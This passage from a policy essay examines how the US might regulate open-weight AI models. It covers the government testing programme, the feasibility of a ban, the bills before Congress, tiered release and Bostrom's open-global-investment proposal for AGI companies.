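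Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* objected that Amodei's remedies favour "whoever already owns the compute". The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights, but he did not deny lobbying for narrower limits.

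On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its new testing programme would exclude Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme also excludes American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state agency report based on American press accounts. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and companies take part voluntarily. The government may add open models later if their abilities increase sharply.

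The programme therefore omits the models that most need testing before release, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterwards. The US government could require American developers to hand over their models before release, but it cannot make Moonshot do so. It can still test the published weights of Chinese models, as it did with K3, which at least helps defenders prepare.

The administration has not carried out the most severe options. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. By 15 October it had not added any over distillation and had no comprehensive new policy on the practice, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced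 its own defences, such as preventing users from editing a conversation's history in ways that might expose the model's reasoning.

China could also restrict the supply. Beijing had threatened to retaliate against any American penalties, and Uren reported that it was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. Such restrictions would affect only future models, since people already have copies of K3.

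### Whether a ban could work

In *Where the Weight Lies* (November 2026), Meyers asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. The first two questions have different answers for a model like K3 and one like gpt-oss.

An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the government could enforce a ban on open models that fail safety tests. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. Some criminals would still get the models, but the author points out that governments ban guns even though criminals sometimes get them.

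The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises harder cases that officials would have to decide, such as an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. The article compares the proposals to American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and recommends regulating what people do with models instead.

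A ban would probably work best against large models, which few people can run themselves anyway. Most people who want to run K3 have to use a supplier that the government can inspect or fine, whereas the smaller gpt-oss model fits on a memory stick and runs on a laptop. A ban would therefore work less well each year as smaller models reach the same ability as larger ones.

According to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, Joe Khawam similarly thinks export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if they target the supply of computing power or the services that help customers adapt a model. Controls on the weights themselves face legal as well as practical obstacles. American export rules, for instance, have long excluded most published technology.

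The case for a ban also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Amodei dismissed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack. Such a ban would protect American developers from cheaper competitors but do little for safety. Banning any model that failed a test, whatever its origin, would be easier to defend, but officials would need a test they could trust.

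### What Congress is considering

Congress has before it bills that regulate nearly every ingredient. The table gives their state in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it would control | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Chips and the machines that make them | Congressional leaders have agreed to put them in the defence bill, which has not passed |
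| Remote Access Security Act | Rented chips | The House has passed it |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers | Its Democratic author is rewriting it |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | The release of models | Still a draft when Reuters reported on it in September |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Nothing directly; it promotes American open models and publicises the risks of foreign ones | It advanced in early September |
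| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development itself | Introduced in September, with little chance of passing |

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed rules for developers that have trained the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says these companies would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors inspect them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI.

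The two also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was revising in November. Her new version would let states keep laws at least as protective as the federal ones. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As of late November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Rules like these make the company the ingredient to control, which is sensible if only a large organisation can build AGI. Officials can find such a company, question its staff and read its records. The rules could fail if a small group can turn a published model into something much more dangerous, because that group might have no revenue and so fall outside them. A company with $400 million in revenue could also publish a model without the audit that its larger rivals would have to do first.

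The Senate draft comes closer to regulating release. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block release suits open weights because it applies before the weights are public. It would not stop a foreign developer from publishing.

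A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could order a company to dissolve.

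According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill's summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that definition, the ban would also cover AGI. The modification clause matters for open weights because a better harness might count as an easy modification.

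The new department would also oversee the destruction of any existing superintelligence. It could do that if the system were in a few known data centres, but not if thousands of people had copies. The ban therefore relies on the capacity claim in two ways, because officials must be able to find a forbidden project and the project must still need a large cluster. The bill directs the US to seek international agreements and use export controls, since a US ban alone would not stop developers elsewhere.

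Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The new Democratic majorities probably help the FRONTIER Act more than the Sanders bill, because many Democrats campaigned on regulating AI but few have backed a ban.

### Release in stages

Some proposals would make openness depend on what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues recommend a tiered system that lets developers release a model more openly if they have carefully assessed its risks and shown that its safeguards work. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a similar system, in which some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers access restricted medical databases.

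American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting one to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the models would have to be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that few may qualify.

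Tiered rules suit models of different sizes and abilities better than a single rule for all open weights, but they depend on testers being able to predict what people will do with a model after release. A tester who uses a poor harness or too little inference may put a model in the wrong tier.

Restricting weights to verified users has a further problem if a copy is most of what an attacker needs. Suppose 100 organisations hold the weights and each has an independent 1% chance a year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

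1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

If AGI needs large computing clusters, a leak matters less, because most people who obtain the file cannot do much with it. Restricted release is therefore safest when AGI depends on more than software.

### Opening the company instead of the code

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes sharing AGI's benefits by letting people around the world buy shares in the companies that build it. The code and weights could stay closed. Governments would set safety rules, and the host country would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks today's arrangements are already fairly close to this.

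In one version, a single American company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, would be listed on the stock market. A foreign country and its citizens might own up to a fifth of it, even if that country were a US rival. He hopes that rivals expecting a share of the profits will be less willing to join a dangerous race. In his earlier model of such races, the leader can take more care when there is less enmity, and shared ownership might reduce enmity without giving anyone the code.

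Many people cannot afford shares, but Bostrom compares his plan with an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world shares the benefits equally and nobody else gets anything, the coefficient is

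*G* = 1 − *p*.

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so a project that benefited all Americans equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, so his plan is slightly less unequal by this measure. Taxes on AGI Corp's profits would spread the benefits further.

Sanders has proposed a different kind of public ownership. Perticone reports in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI* that in June 2026 Sanders called for the federal government to take half of the stock in AI companies and pay some of the proceeds to Americans through a sovereign wealth fund. That would give poor Americans money from shares they could not afford to buy, but foreigners would gain nothing. It would also conflict with Bostrom's plan, which depends on governments promising not to seize shares in this way.

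Owning shares also differs from having power. Bostrom gives the example of a company in which some shares could carry 1,000 votes and others one. If the founders held all the 1,000-vote shares, and these made up 1% of the total, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but a company's founders have an obvious reason to resist.

The version with one company increases the danger further. Governments might help AGI Corp stay ahead by denying chips to its competitors and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. If AGI Corp then misused its position, customers would have no comparable supplier. A version with several companies limits each one's power, but a company that refuses to sell something harmful may lose the business to another.

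A closed government project has the same problem. Bostrom points out that Harry Truman did not learn about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, until he became president. AGI could also do much of the work of police, intelligence analysts and soldiers, so a leader who controlled it might need far fewer people to cooperate.

Astral Codex Ten observes that only open weights can truly belong to their user, and that people who rely on closed models must accept the company's conditions. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models also make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

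Open weights protect people from being cut off, at least if they can run them. They offer less protection against a company or government with far more chips, which can run many more copies and build the next version first. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, warns that free weights can create a new kind of dependence if the company that gives them away also sells the services around them.

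Bostrom's plan would keep the technology closed and try to limit its owners through shareholders, law and property rights. It would fail if the software assumption were right and the weights leaked, because shares in AGI Corp would be worth much less once anyone could run its product. It could also fail if the host government broke its promises, because foreign shareholders would have no vote on a government order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users. Bostrom suggests putting some of AGI Corp's data centres in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort, but the threat of seizure would be weak if AGI no longer needed large data centres.
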